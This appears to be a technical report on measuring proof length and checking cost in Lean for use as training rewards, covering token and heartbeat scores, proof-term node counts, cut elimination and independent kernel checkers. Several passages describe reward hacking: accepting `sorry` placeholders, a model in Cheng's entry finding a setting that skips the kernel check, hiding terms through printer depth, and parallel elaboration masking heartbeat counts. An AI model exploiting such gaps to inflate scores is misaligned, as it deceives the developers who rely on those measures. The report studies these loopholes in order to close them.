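Zhang and colleagues found that a line break after the `:=` that introduces the proof adds one token, although layout isn't supposed to affect the count. They changed the layout of all 60 proofs to avoid this. The edit doesn't change the mathematics, but a policy in training would quickly find it if the reward used the same counter.

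Names with dots offer a larger saving. A dotted name is one token, so `h.2.1`, which means "the first part of the second part of h", costs no more than `h`. The readable alternative is to unpack `h` at the start and name its parts:

```
obtain ⟨x, hx, hy⟩ := h
```

This line uses ten tokens, and writing `h.2.1` wherever the proof needs `hx` uses no extra tokens. Cheng automatically applied this replacement and others that save tokens without changing the argument. The result is harder to read because the reader has to work out which fact `h.2.1` refers to.

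The most dangerous error is accepting an incomplete proof. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which normally triggers a warning. One search tactic suggests a proof containing `sorry` when it fails. Such a proof is short and does almost no work, and Rao and colleagues note that it would look like the most efficient one available. Cheng found that one library's settings turn the warning off, and an unfinished proof there appeared to gain 5.63 points until he caught it. His system now forces the warning on. For most proofs in the last stage, it also lists the axioms the finished proof depends on, which exposes a placeholder wherever it is hidden.

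Heartbeats were easier to reproduce than tokens. The organizers released no heartbeat counts for the original proofs of the final problems, so the teams measured them. Cheng's method came within 0.71% of the published counts on every practice problem, and counts from two machines differed by at most 0.09% on the final problems. To reduce the effect of noise on close comparisons, his system measures the old and new proofs one after the other. It compares the new proof's worse reading with the old proof's better one, and requires a saving of at least one token or three units.

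The version of Lean affected heartbeat counts more than the machine did. Several practice problems reappeared in the final round with a newer main version of Lean, and their old counts were up to 34% too high. If a reward divides by stored heartbeat counts, they must be recomputed after every upgrade.

With these precautions, Cheng's predictions for nine uploads were all within 0.07 points of the official score. Measurement this accurate is therefore possible, but the teams spent weeks checking their results against published answers, and a developer who invents a new measure won't have any to check against.

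### Library lemmas are free length

The 27-token proof of `putnam_1964_b2` uses an existing Mathlib lemma, `Set.Intersecting.is_max_iff_card_eq`, in place of the argument about complements. By that lemma, a family of overlapping sets is as large as possible exactly when it contains half of all the subsets. The proof doubles both sides of the equation, rewrites the goal into the lemma's form and leaves the remaining details to automation.

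A Mathlib lemma's name counts as one token, however long its proof is. Using the lemma also adds few heartbeats, because Lean checked its proof when it built Mathlib and now only has to confirm that the lemma applies. The automated tactic `grind` is also a single word, but it searches for a proof each time someone compiles the code, and the heartbeat count includes that search. The combined score therefore favors finding the right lemma over using a tactic to rediscover the argument.

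Library maintainers mostly want proofs shortened by citing known results, because such proofs are easier to follow and repair, and the library has to prove each result only once. About a third of the tokens in Rao and colleagues' final proofs are lemma names, which suggests that the search had already removed much of the other text. Because citations shorten proofs, the score also partly measures what the library contains. An equally skilled policy could need 27 tokens to prove a theorem with today's Mathlib and hundreds with a version that lacked the relevant lemma.

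The extreme case is a library that already contains the theorem to be proved. A policy can then cite the theorem in a handful of tokens and learn nothing about proving. This can happen by accident, because most of the Arena's theorems come from working libraries. Milikic and colleagues refuse to check a proof if the code above it already defines the target theorem, and Rao and colleagues search only the declarations available at that point in the file. These checks exclude exact copies and later results, but not a slightly more general version of the theorem under another name. It isn't obvious that a penalty should discourage citing such a version.

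### Work moved outside the proof

As section 1 explained, a policy can hide heartbeats by moving slow steps into lemmas above the theorem, and the same move would hide tokens. The Arena prevents this by accepting only the text of the proof. A proof can still establish intermediate claims with `have`, but their tokens and heartbeats count in full.

The restriction also excludes a legitimate kind of improvement. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes a system that makes machine-written proofs reusable by moving parts of them into separate theorems, without trying to minimize length. On proofs of Putnam problems, a language model graded its results above those of a plain coding agent, with the largest gains in readability and the design of the theorem statements. A language model's grades are weaker evidence than human review, but the Arena's score cannot measure such gains.

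Suppose a 300-token proof contains a 120-token block. Moving the block into its own theorem takes 30 tokens for the new statement, and citing it takes 5. The main proof falls to 185 tokens, a 38% saving, but the total the policy wrote rises to 335, a 12% increase. If a second 300-token proof needs the same block, the total for both falls from 600 tokens to 520. A reward that scores one theorem at a time therefore either over-rewards the move, by counting only the main proof, or discourages a lemma that would reduce the total once another proof used it.

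The Arena also bans several constructs inside the proof. Some let Lean accept a claim without a full proof or trust compiled code instead of the kernel. Others run programs during compilation, define new syntax that could hide a long argument behind a short word, or refer to the heartbeat counter. Any submission containing one scores 0. The organizers enforce the ban by searching the text for a fixed list of patterns. Cheng recommends that they also check which axioms each proof uses, because a pattern search doesn't show what the text does when Lean runs it.

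Zhang and colleagues screened their 53,972 candidates against a similar list, then checked the axioms of every proof that compiled. Their tool rejected 58 candidates for a placeholder or an added axiom, 20 for an attempt to change a Lean option, and 17 for code that runs during compilation. These numbers are small, but the model's instructions forbade such constructs, and no training had rewarded it for using them.

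The model in Cheng's open-track entry found a setting that skips the kernel's check, and the Arena's filter allowed it. Cheng tried the setting on four problems in the closed track. The official score was 87.13 with it and 86.24 without it, a difference of about 13 points on each of the four. Skipping the check lowered the heartbeat count, which includes the kernel's work, but didn't improve the proofs. Cheng withdrew those uploads before the deadline.

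## Measuring the proof terms themselves: Lean GPT-f and OpenAI's mathematics library

The Arena scores the text of a proof and the work Lean does to process it, but not the size of the proof term that the kernel checks. A penalty on term size looks attractive because a policy can't avoid it by leaving steps to a tactic. The term has to include a justification for everything the tactic proves. Researchers have compared the term sizes of human and machine-written Lean proofs since 2021, and in October 2026 Aryal measured term size for about 26,000 proofs from OpenAI's mathematics library.

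### From Metamath to printed Lean terms

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained GPT-f, a language model that writes proofs in Metamath. Metamath has no high-level tactics, so the text of a proof is close to what the computer checks. Every step applies an axiom or an earlier theorem after replacing its variables with expressions. Adding two integers of up to nine digits takes 48 steps on average, where Lean would need one call to a tactic. A penalty on the number of steps in a Metamath proof would therefore come close to penalizing the checked proof itself, although one step can contain a much longer expression than another.

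GPT-f found 23 proofs shorter than those in Metamath's main library, and the library's maintainers accepted them. Polu and Sutskever had not trained it to write short proofs. They sampled proofs of theorems already in the library, compared lengths, and checked that the shorter proofs used no additional axioms. One user was impressed that GPT-f found much shorter proofs even though the community had recently run a program to shorten the whole library.

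Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, built a similar prover for Lean, known as Lean GPT-f. More than a third of the proofs it found were shorter than the human proofs in Mathlib and produced smaller terms, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. However, it proved fewer than half of the theorems in the test set, and its search stopped after 512 expansions or ten minutes, so it was more likely to find short proofs than long ones. Still, reviewing a small sample led to 19 changes to Mathlib, some of which cut term size and compile time by a factor of ten.

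One of these proofs has a term a quarter the size of the original's, and in this case the text is shorter too. The lemma states that a map between Lie algebras sends an ideal to zero exactly when the ideal lies in the map's kernel. The human proof unfolds the definitions and argues about individual elements in both directions. Lean GPT-f's proof rewrites the goal slightly and cites a general lemma about ideals.

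A proof with a longer text can have a smaller proof term. In *simplicity*, a thread on Lean's public chat, Berman, Carneiro and colleagues (2021) discussed a contributed proof that used `rw` where `simp` would have taken fewer characters. Berman asked whether the model had learned that `rw` was simpler. Han answered that it had learned only to predict the tactics people use in Mathlib. A separate script replayed the model's proofs and compared the length of each printed proof term with that of the library's. `rw` makes the rewrites that the user names and records a justification for each. `simp` simplifies whatever it can, and its term must include a justification for every change, including the steps needed to reach inside a larger expression, so the term can be larger even when the call is shorter.

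Printed length is a poor measure of a term, though, because it depends on the printer's settings. By default, Lean hides arguments that a reader can infer. Han said that printing everything made the terms about ten times as long, but the direct proof from section 1 grows only from 40 characters to 52 when the printer shows the hidden arguments of its two lemmas. Because the increase varies so widely, changing the setting could reverse a comparison between two proofs. Han and colleagues also note that when they printed terms for training data, the printer dropped everything beyond a certain depth. If a reward used the same setting, a policy could hide most of a term by nesting it deeply.

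### Five sizes for one proof

Aryal avoids these problems by counting nodes instead. The count still depends on how the author arranged the proof, so Aryal compares several versions of it. The last column gives their sizes for the doubling term from section 1, written with nineteen named parts.

| Version | What is in it | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| As written | all the author's cuts | 79 |
| Cut-free | no cuts; each use of a claim becomes a copy of its proof | 2,097,151 |
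| Best layout | only those of the author's cuts that save space | 79 |
| Named repeats | a name for every repeated part worth naming, whether or not the author named it | 79 |
| Fully shared | each distinct part of the cut-free proof, counted once | 21 |

The cut-free size is a baseline that doesn't depend on another library. If a proof is larger than its cut-free version, its intermediate claims add more to its size than they save.

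Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, compares two versions of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. One derives a contradiction directly and has 74 nodes. The other first proves that every finite set misses some prime, then derives the theorem, and has 94. When Nikolaou's program removes the intermediate lemma and similar detours, both versions become the same 78-node proof, so the first grows by four nodes and the second shrinks by 16.

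That experiment used a small proof checker written for the study. In Lean, Nikolaou found that differently written versions of one argument never reduced to the same form. Eliminating cuts removes the effect of where an author put the `have` steps, but not the effect of choosing one tactic or library lemma over another.

### When a claim pays for its name

Whether a cut saves space depends on the size of the claim's proof and how often the author uses the claim. Let the proof have p nodes, and suppose the author uses the claim u times. Writing the proof out at every use takes u · p nodes. Naming it takes p nodes for the proof, one for the `have`, and one for each use of the name, or p + u + 1 in total. Naming is smaller when p + u + 1 < u · p, which is the same as

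(u − 1) · p > u + 1.

If the claim is used once, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2, so naming it always adds two nodes. If it is used twice, naming it reduces the node count only when its proof has at least four nodes, and if it is used three times, only when its proof has at least three.

We can test the rule on the theorem from section 1, where the claim a ≤ c has a three-node proof made of the transitivity lemma and its two hypotheses. A proof of "a ≤ c and a ≤ c + 1" can use this claim twice. If we add a number d with c ≤ d, a proof of "a ≤ d and a ≤ d + 1" can use the claim a ≤ d twice, and that claim takes five nodes to prove.

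| Theorem | p | u | Nodes with the claim named | Nodes with its proof written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≤ c + 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| a ≤ c and a ≤ c + 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| a ≤ d and a ≤ d + 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

The rule predicts two extra nodes, no change, and two fewer nodes, which matches the counts. It leaves out the nodes in the claim's statement. Lean's terms do contain the statement, so if a penalty counted its s nodes too, the right side would become u + 1 + s and fewer claims would reduce the total node count.

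Aryal applies the rule from the innermost claim outward, because removing one claim changes the size of the proofs around it.

### OpenAI's library against Mathlib

OpenAI released its mathematics repository in October 2026, with 721 machine-generated manuscripts. According to Nikolaou, about 42% of the main results have Lean formalizations. The Lean part has 524 projects and 26 million lines, too much to compile on Aryal's laptop, so Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 projects, using the same version of Mathlib as OpenAI. The comparison also includes two human research projects and some smaller AI-written collections, among them a formalization of sphere packing by Math Inc's system Gauss and AxiomProver's solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition. The figures below cover proofs with at least ten steps.

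| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing | Putnam 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs measured | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 | 3,553 | 353 |
| Proofs with a cut | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% | 73% |
| Cuts used exactly once | 74% | 77% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Proofs larger with their cuts than without | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 67% |

The gap between 13% and 40% arises mainly because fewer of Mathlib's proofs contain any cuts. Among proofs with at least one cut, about 76% of Mathlib's (13 out of 17) and 85% of OpenAI's (40 out of 47) are larger with their cuts than without them. So even in Mathlib's reviewed proofs, the cuts usually save no space overall.

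There are also few extra nodes. The average OpenAI proof is about 5% larger than its best layout, compared with about 1% for Mathlib and 14% for sphere packing. The difference between OpenAI and Mathlib is small but very consistent. A random OpenAI project has more of this redundancy than a random Mathlib project 95% of the time, and more than a random human research project 85% of the time. Almost all the redundancy comes from claims used exactly once.

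Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, found the same pattern in four other AI-written libraries by counting `have` and `suffices` steps in the source. Those libraries average between 0.81 and 3.22 such steps per theorem, compared with 0.21 in Mathlib. But Mathlib's archive of one-off proofs, which people write and review, averages 0.89. Someone proving a single result has less reason to turn each step into a reusable lemma, so part of the difference may reflect a library's purpose rather than its author.

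A proof with a short text can still have redundant claims in its term. *LeanPolish* makes small edits to proofs and keeps those that Lean accepts. It removed 19.8% of the bytes from Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs and 0.24% from Mathlib. It removed only 1.2% from AxiomProver's Putnam solutions, although two thirds of the proofs that Aryal measured in that collection are larger with their cuts than without them.

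### How much of the length is automation

The median OpenAI project has 27 steps per theorem, and the median Mathlib project has 18.5. Most of that gap comes from the certificates that tactics such as `omega` and `ring` write into the term. OpenAI's proofs call this kind of automation 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Mathlib's. As a result, certificates make up 32% of the steps in OpenAI's terms and 9% of those in Mathlib's.

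Removing those shares from the medians leaves about 18 steps for OpenAI and 17 for Mathlib. This calculation is rough because it applies an overall share to a median, but it suggests that certificates account for most of the 8.5-step difference. They don't account for all of it, because OpenAI's proofs are still longer in 73% of random pairs of projects when only proofs that call no automation are compared, down from 87% for all proofs.

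The redundant claims are a separate habit. On proofs without automation, OpenAI's projects have more redundancy than Mathlib's in 94% of pairs, almost the same as before. Often the two habits occur together, in a line like

```
have h : a = b := by omega
```

whose claim the proof uses once. Inlining the claim saves two nodes and leaves the certificate in place. A policy trained to reduce term size would often gain more by replacing `omega` with a suitable lemma.

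Aryal also compared the kinds of steps in the proofs, ignoring names and most of the mathematical content. OpenAI's mix of steps differed from Mathlib's by 280 bits on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, while random samples of Mathlib typically differed from the rest of the library by 49 bits. Treating each certificate as a single step reduced the 280 bits to 182, so about a third of the difference came from the tools. The rest came from other features of the proofs, possibly including their subjects.

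### Repeats that nobody named

Naming a claim that is used only once can waste space in a proof, as can repeating a long argument instead of naming it. To measure missed savings, Aryal removes every cut (a named intermediate claim) and looks for identical subproofs in the result. Realized compression is the share of the available saving that the proof's original cuts achieve. It assumes the best layout, so it ignores cuts that waste space.

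| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by the author's cuts | 2.0% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Saved by naming every repeat worth naming | 2.7% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| Realized compression | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| Realized compression, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |

The first two rows convert Aryal's averages into the percentage of a typical proof's cut-free size that cuts save. OpenAI's cuts save slightly more than Mathlib's, but OpenAI's realized compression is lower because its proofs contain almost three times as much repetition to remove.

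Certificates explain much of this, because they contain repetition and an author can't name a subproof inside one. Without automation, OpenAI still realizes only 55% of the available compression, against 86% for Mathlib, but individual projects overlap a good deal. In random pairs of one project from each, OpenAI's has the higher share 36% of the time. The evidence for missed savings is therefore weaker than the evidence for redundant claims.

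Mathlib also has extreme cases, such as the theorem that the Cartan matrix of E₈, an 8-by-8 table of integers from the theory of Lie algebras, has determinant 1. The cut-free proof has 561,653 nodes, and the author's layout does not reduce that count. Naming the repeated parts would bring it down to 21,052 nodes, a 27-fold reduction, and counting each distinct part once gives 8,156. The repetition comes from a tactic that writes the same subproof into the term many times. The author could remove it only by using a different tactic or arranging the calculation differently.

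Aryal's measure counts only identical repeats. A lemma proved for every n can replace separate arguments for n = 3 and n = 10, but those arguments contain different numbers, so the program doesn't count them as repeats. Realized compression therefore underestimates how much a good lemma can save.

### How large a cut-free proof can get

The logician Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that any proof in the standard systems of logic has a cut-free form. In practice, that form may be too large to write down. Some proofs in Mathlib contain hundreds of nested cuts, and their cut-free forms are 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times as large. The doubling term grows in the same way, and 300 levels of it would multiply the size by about 2³⁰⁰.

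In theory the growth can be much worse. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed that the cut-free size can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials in the size of the original. Growth that fast requires claims that are rules, such as "A implies B". Substituting the proof of such a rule where the author applied it can create a new cut, and removing that cut can create more. Such new cuts appear in only 0.8% of Mathlib's proofs and 1.9% of OpenAI's. In every collection, sharing could halve the size of only a few percent of proofs.

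Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all the code for the measuring program, and the theory also gave Aryal a way to test it. According to the theory, new cuts should appear only when a proof contains a claim that is a rule. The program's first results broke this law in more than half of the Mathlib proofs where new cuts appeared. These violations came from errors in the program, which had not, for example, counted "s is a subset of t" as a rule about elements. After several corrections, the law held for every proof in every collection.

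Aryal averages logarithms instead of adding up sizes, because removing the cuts can make a single proof 2⁴⁵⁰ times as large. An early version of the analysis used totals, which one Mathlib proof would have dominated. A reward based on tree size would need the same precaution, since repetition inside certificates can make a term very large even with its cuts left in.

### What the comparison cannot separate

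Aryal cautions that the libraries cover different subjects and that the comparisons of proof terms don't control for this. In Asher and Pellegrino's figures, Mathlib has 22 nodes of proof term per token of proof text overall, but its top-level areas range from 11 to 98, which suggests that subject has a large effect. The four AI-written libraries they studied range from 11 to 27, so those libraries don't stand out from Mathlib on this ratio.

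All the proofs also had to compile with the same version of Lean and Mathlib, and some written for other versions failed. The sphere packing formalization lost 20% of its theorems, the Putnam solutions 11%, and a set of Olympiad solutions 67%. Long proofs failed more often, so the surviving collections look more concise than the originals.

Mathlib is an unusual reference because reviewers have shortened its proofs and made them follow a house style, while OpenAI's projects each aim at particular results. The human research projects are a fairer comparison, but Aryal had only 11 of them, from two efforts. Comparing each proof with its own cut-free form depends less on Mathlib, because a claim that a proof uses once adds two nodes in any library, but this comparison doesn't explain why one library has more such claims.

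### What a penalty on term size would reward

Term size has some practical advantages as a target. When Aryal compiled several OpenAI projects in two ways, 99.8% of 2,879 proofs had the same term size both times. Measuring the size also takes little computation once Lean has built the term. With a limit of 200,000 distinct nodes per proof, Aryal's program skipped only 10 of about 254,000 Mathlib proofs. But these figures come from finished proofs, and neither Aryal nor Han and colleagues trained a prover to make its terms smaller, so the effects of such training have to be worked out from the counting rules.

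A penalty on tree size as written encourages a policy to name what it reuses (section 1), but it would also reward removing every claim that the policy uses only once. In a proof of 27 nodes, inlining one such claim reduces the size by 7%, but the reader would lose a statement of what the proof has established so far. Claims used only once are common even in Mathlib, where they make up 74% of all cuts. A token penalty would also reward removing them, since their names and statements take up text.

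A developer can remove this incentive by inlining one-use claims before counting. The first proof in the table of examples would then have four nodes whether or not it named a ≤ c, so the policy could use whichever version was easier to write. The count should still include unused claims, because deleting them makes the proof shorter and easier to follow. Aryal's program already calculates the effects of unused, one-use and repeatedly used claims separately, so the change would be simple.

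Penalizing shared size would create a different problem, because the policy would earn a small reward for removing even useful names and writing the same argument again. In the last example from that table, naming a ≤ d reduces the tree from 12 nodes to 10. But the version with the proof written out twice has only seven distinct nodes, while the named version has nine, because the `have` and the name are nodes too. Repeating the argument would also make the text longer, and Lean would usually have to elaborate the argument twice. Aryal's fully shared size avoids this problem by removing all cuts before counting distinct parts. Both versions then have seven nodes, so naming the claim doesn't change the penalty.

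Penalties on tree size and shared size would also affect automation differently. The tree size of the cut-free E₈ proof is 69 times its shared size, which counts only distinct parts. A tree-size penalty would discourage the tactic that produced the repetition, even if the alternative were a long calculation written out by hand. A shared-size penalty would mostly ignore the repetition but still count the rest of the certificate. If a developer counted each certificate as a single node, as Aryal does in one comparison, the policy could leave any amount of work to `omega` and add only one node to the total. The tactic count had the same weakness. None of these measures captures how long the kernel takes to check the term.

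Certificates also change when the tactics do. Mathlib recently switched from `omega` to a newer tactic, `lia`, for the same kind of problem. If a proof calls another tactic that uses one of these internally, an update could change the size of the proof's term even if its text stays the same. A training run that penalizes term size should therefore fix the versions of Lean and Mathlib, as it would if it penalized heartbeats. It should also count the auxiliary theorems that Lean sometimes splits off from a long proof as part of that proof, as Aryal does. Otherwise a policy could lower its count by getting Lean to move part of the term elsewhere.

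Most of the space saved by reuse comes from sharing lemmas between proofs. Inlining the `have` steps changes the size of the average proof by only a few percent, whereas inlining all of a project's own lemmas makes the median project about 2.1 times as large in Mathlib and 2.8 times as large in OpenAI's library. Aryal found no significant difference between the two libraries in this growth. A penalty applied to one theorem at a time doesn't count this larger saving, and neither does the Arena's score.

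Counting the terms of a whole file, with each lemma counted once, would reward that reuse within the file. It would also discourage splitting a proof into lemmas that the policy uses only once, which is common in some AI-written libraries. Asher and Pellegrino found that declarations used exactly once contain 61% of the text in Atlas, a library from Meta, compared with 31% in Mathlib. Some of those lemmas may still make a long proof easier to read, so the developer would have to decide whether to exempt them from the penalty, as with one-use claims inside a proof.

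## Checking finished terms again: the Lean Kernel Arena

When someone compiles a Lean file, the kernel checks each proof term once. Anyone can later repeat the check with a different program, using only the term. Kernel time therefore measures the work of checking a proof, separately from the work of finding it.

Carneiro (2024) explains in *Lean4Lean* that Lean lets users program the elaborator, and that a malicious or faulty program can add a theorem to Lean's environment without sending it through the kernel. A second check of the compiled files catches this. Training can reward a policy for finding such a bypass, so a developer may want the second check whether or not the reward penalizes the compute it uses.

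### A competition between checkers

The Lean Kernel Arena, a separate project from the Lean Refactor Arena, runs checkers on a common set of tests. It had five checkers in February 2026 and 36 entries on November 28, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX. The checkers read a file of exported terms instead of Lean source. James Hanson explained in a discussion on Lean's public chat that each node of a term has its own entry in this file and that entries refer to each other by number, so one entry can stand for a part that the term uses many times. The file also contains everything the theorem depends on. The export of `Nat.add_succ`, a basic fact about addition with a one-line proof, is 572 lines long.

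On November 28, the suite had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no required answer. The arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, how fast they check Mathlib, and how few tests they decline. A crash or a timeout counts as declining.

The Mathlib export is 5.9 GB, with 112.1 million lines, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. Of the 36 entries, 25 accept it. These are some of their results:

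| Checker | Language | Time | Memory | Wrong answers in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 s | 5.0 GB | none |
| gruszka | Rust | 77 s | 2.7 GB | none |
| rpylean | Python | 96 s | 4.4 GB | accepts 4 invalid proofs |
| kefir | Rust | 5.7 min | 2.5 GB | none |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB | none |
| official, nightly build | C++ | 27.3 min | 9.9 GB | none |
| official, version 4.35.0 | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB | none |
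| Lean4Lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB | rejects 7 valid proofs |
| tenet-hs | Haskell | 53.5 min | 11.5 GB | none |

The times are instruction counts converted at 6 billion instructions per second, so they don't reflect any speedup from running on several cores. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* page, results are comparable only within one round of the competition, because the checkers, tests and Lean version change between rounds.

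nano-lean is 32 times as fast as the official kernel on the same terms. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, attributed its speed to having only one job, which allows simpler data structures and memory management. Lean4Lean is less independent than the others, because Carneiro derived it from the C++ kernel and it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs.

### What a kernel does with each node

Carneiro's program follows the C++ kernel closely, so his account of the main steps applies to both. Inference, comparison and reduction can each make the running time differ from what you would expect from the node count.

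To infer a type, the kernel may have to substitute arguments into a lemma's whole statement. The lemma's name counts as one node in the proof term, however large the statement is. Two terms of the same size can therefore take different amounts of work to check, depending on the lemmas they cite.

The kernel compares expressions when, for example, an argument's type has to match the type a lemma requires. This takes almost no time if the two are identical, but otherwise the kernel may have to unfold definitions on both sides, and the time needed depends on what it tries first. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/irrelevance-before-evaluation"* has a checker compare two proofs of the same trivial statement, one of which is slow to evaluate. Lean treats any two proofs of one statement as equal by definition, so a checker can finish at once if it starts by comparing the statements. A checker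 that evaluates the slow proof needs a number of steps proportional to n², where n is 200 in the test.

Reduction has the largest effect, since a single node can start a long computation. The amount of computation varies even for simple arithmetic. Carneiro explains that the kernel stores natural numbers in binary and has built-in code for operations such as multiplication, so it can evaluate 1,000 × 1,000 in one step. But the kernel has to unfold a user's own recursive multiplication function repeatedly.

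Caching has the opposite effect. It makes large terms quick to check, as with the doubling term from section 1, but only if the checker detects the repetition. Carneiro notes that labels attached to an expression don't change its meaning but do change its fingerprint, which affects some of the kernel's caches. Two copies of a subterm with different labels may therefore take twice as long to check as two identical copies. One test in the Kernel Arena, `repeated-subproblem`, appears to target caching. The official kernel finishes it in 33 milliseconds, while a deliberately naive kernel by Joachim Breitner, who runs the competition, exceeds the time limit.

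A checker can also skip some comparisons. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* page describes a version of nanoda that doesn't compare two proofs when they are matching arguments of the same function and the kernel has already established that both expressions have valid types. This version took 41% less time than the official kernel on one large test. But in the later results, nanoda without the shortcut took 49% less time than the official kernel on a test of the same name, so the shortcut may not explain the gain.

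### Equal sizes and unequal times

Because every node has its own entry, the size of an export roughly tracks the number of stored nodes. On whole libraries, it also gives a fair idea of checking time. For the seven largest exports, from 332 MB to 5.9 GB, the official kernel takes between 2.8 and 7.5 minutes per gigabyte. On smaller tests the relationship breaks down:

| Test | Size of export | Official kernel | nano-lean |
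|---|---|---|---|
| `init-prelude` | 3.6 MB | 0.38 s | 0.025 s |
| `magma-list-pair-n7` | 595.9 KB | 1.71 s | 0.19 s |
| `magma-list-pair-n21` | 595.4 KB | 18.6 s | 2.2 s |
| `proj-applied-struct` | 110.6 KB | 14.0 s | 0.001 s |

The third export is slightly smaller than the second but takes the official kernel 11 times as long to check. The last is the smallest, and at its rate a gigabyte would take about 35 hours to check. These tests come from a group meant to compare performance, so they exaggerate how often ordinary proofs are this slow to check for their size. But training also steers a policy toward unusual cases, and a penalty on term size would be small for all four tests compared with a large library proof.

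The last row also shows that a slow term may be slow in only one program. nano-lean checks `proj-applied-struct` about 11,000 times as fast as the official kernel. On `gf3-matrix-product`, nano-lean is only 2.2 times as fast, and gruszka is a third slower than the official kernel. If a developer penalizes the official kernel's time, the policy will learn to avoid terms that other programs check in a millisecond, but penalizing nano-lean's time instead may lead it to produce terms that take most Lean users 14 seconds each to check.

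Upgrading Lean can have a similar effect. RexWang (2025), in *Lean 4.22.0 performance regression with kernel type checking*, reported that the same two-line proof about the first thousand square numbers took seconds before version 4.22.0 and about 84 seconds from that version on. It finished immediately with the kernel's check switched off. The report doesn't establish whether the kernel had become slower or `simp` had started to produce a different term.

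### How much of a build is checking

The kernel's 4% share of Mathlib's build, mentioned in section 4, comes from a 2023 chart that doesn't name the machine. Ullrich (2024), in *Are We Fast Yet*, shows the same chart and lists a desktop i5-8500 and a Ryzen 9 7950X3D as benchmark machines, without saying which one produced the 4%. Stoll (2024), in *Ways to speed up Mathlib*, turned on Lean's profiler and built the April 2024 library on his own computer, which he guessed was about four times as slow as the project's servers. Added up over all files, the build took about 66,600 seconds:

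| Work | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Typeclass search | 24,348 | 36.6% |
| `simp` | 10,287 | 15.4% |
| Running interpreted Lean code | 7,201 | 10.8% |
| Other elaboration | 5,818 | 8.7% |
| Other tactics | 5,509 | 8.3% |
| Loading imports | 4,733 | 7.1% |
| Kernel | 3,119 | 4.7% |

At about the same date, Carneiro timed the kernel on its own, using one thread on a laptop with an Intel i7-1255U processor. The C++ kernel took 44.5 minutes to re-check Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, and Lean4Lean took 58.8. Stoll's kernel total is 52 minutes, so the two measurements roughly agree despite the different machines.

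For 2026, the kernel's share of Mathlib's build time has to be estimated from two sources. Ullrich (2026) reports in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* that an AMD EPYC 9455 builds Mathlib in nine and a half minutes while keeping about 23 cores busy, or about 218 minutes of processor time. The official kernel's 33.7 minutes in the Kernel Arena would be 15% of that. But the Kernel Arena assumes 6 billion instructions per second, while Ullrich's 2024 talk uses 8 billion for Mathlib's benchmarks, and the higher rate would lower the share to 12%. The Arena's figure also includes reading the export and checking Lean's own libraries, and the build and Arena figures are seven months apart. The kernel's share may have risen since 2024, but these numbers don't establish that. They suggest that elaboration still accounts for most of the processor time.

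An average share is a poor predictor of the share for a single proof. In one lemma about number fields that Stoll later profiled, the tactic `convert` took 3.5 seconds and the kernel took 4.3. In a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Kevin Buzzard was surprised to find that a tactic could succeed quickly and leave the kernel with a slow check. Eric Wieser suggested this was probably because authors can mark definitions that the elaborator should avoid unfolding, and the kernel doesn't use those marks. Lean's profiler can report the kernel's total time but doesn't break it down, so finding the slow part of a term takes trial and error.

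### Whether heartbeats include the kernel

A heartbeat penalty covers kernel work only if it runs on the thread whose heartbeats the developer counts. Lean now runs proofs and kernel checks in parallel by default, even within one file, so the main thread can move past a theorem while another thread is still running that theorem's tactics.

Kudryashov (2025), in *Is count_heartbeats broken*, noticed that replacing a call to `aesop`, a search tactic, with a direct term left the reported count unchanged. Stoll posted his number-field lemma in the same discussion. Mathlib's counting command gave 336 units by default and 126,266 with parallel elaboration switched off. The default run also produced warnings that two of the proof's tactics did nothing. With a heartbeat penalty based on the default count, a policy could have used almost any tactic without being penalized. Kim Morrison proposed having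 the command switch off parallel elaboration itself, but a developer who reads the counter directly still has to switch it off.

With parallel elaboration off, the count includes the kernel's work, which also gives a way to measure the kernel alone. Piotrowski (2025), in *measuring proof efficiency*, asked how best to measure the cost of compiling a proof, and Wojciech Nawrocki described a method:

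1. Let Lean finish the proof and take the completed declaration from its records.
2. Switch off parallel elaboration, so that Lean waits for the kernel.
3. Submit the declaration to the kernel again under a new name and count the heartbeats of that call.

Rechecking a finished term doesn't run the tactics again, so the measurement is almost entirely kernel work. Subtracting it from the original total gives an estimate of the work done in elaboration.

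Some kernel work, such as multiplying two numbers of a million digits each with the built-in arithmetic, will still register few heartbeats. A developer who expects proofs that rely on such work should also count processor instructions.

### Isabelle and Rocq

Some proof assistants check a proof while they are finding it. In Isabelle, only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, and tactics call those functions as they run, so the kernel checks each inference immediately. Isabelle normally doesn't store a full proof term, so there is no term size to penalize unless the user asks it to record one. Kernel time is also hard to separate from search time, because the kernel checks some inferences for attempts that the tactic later abandons.

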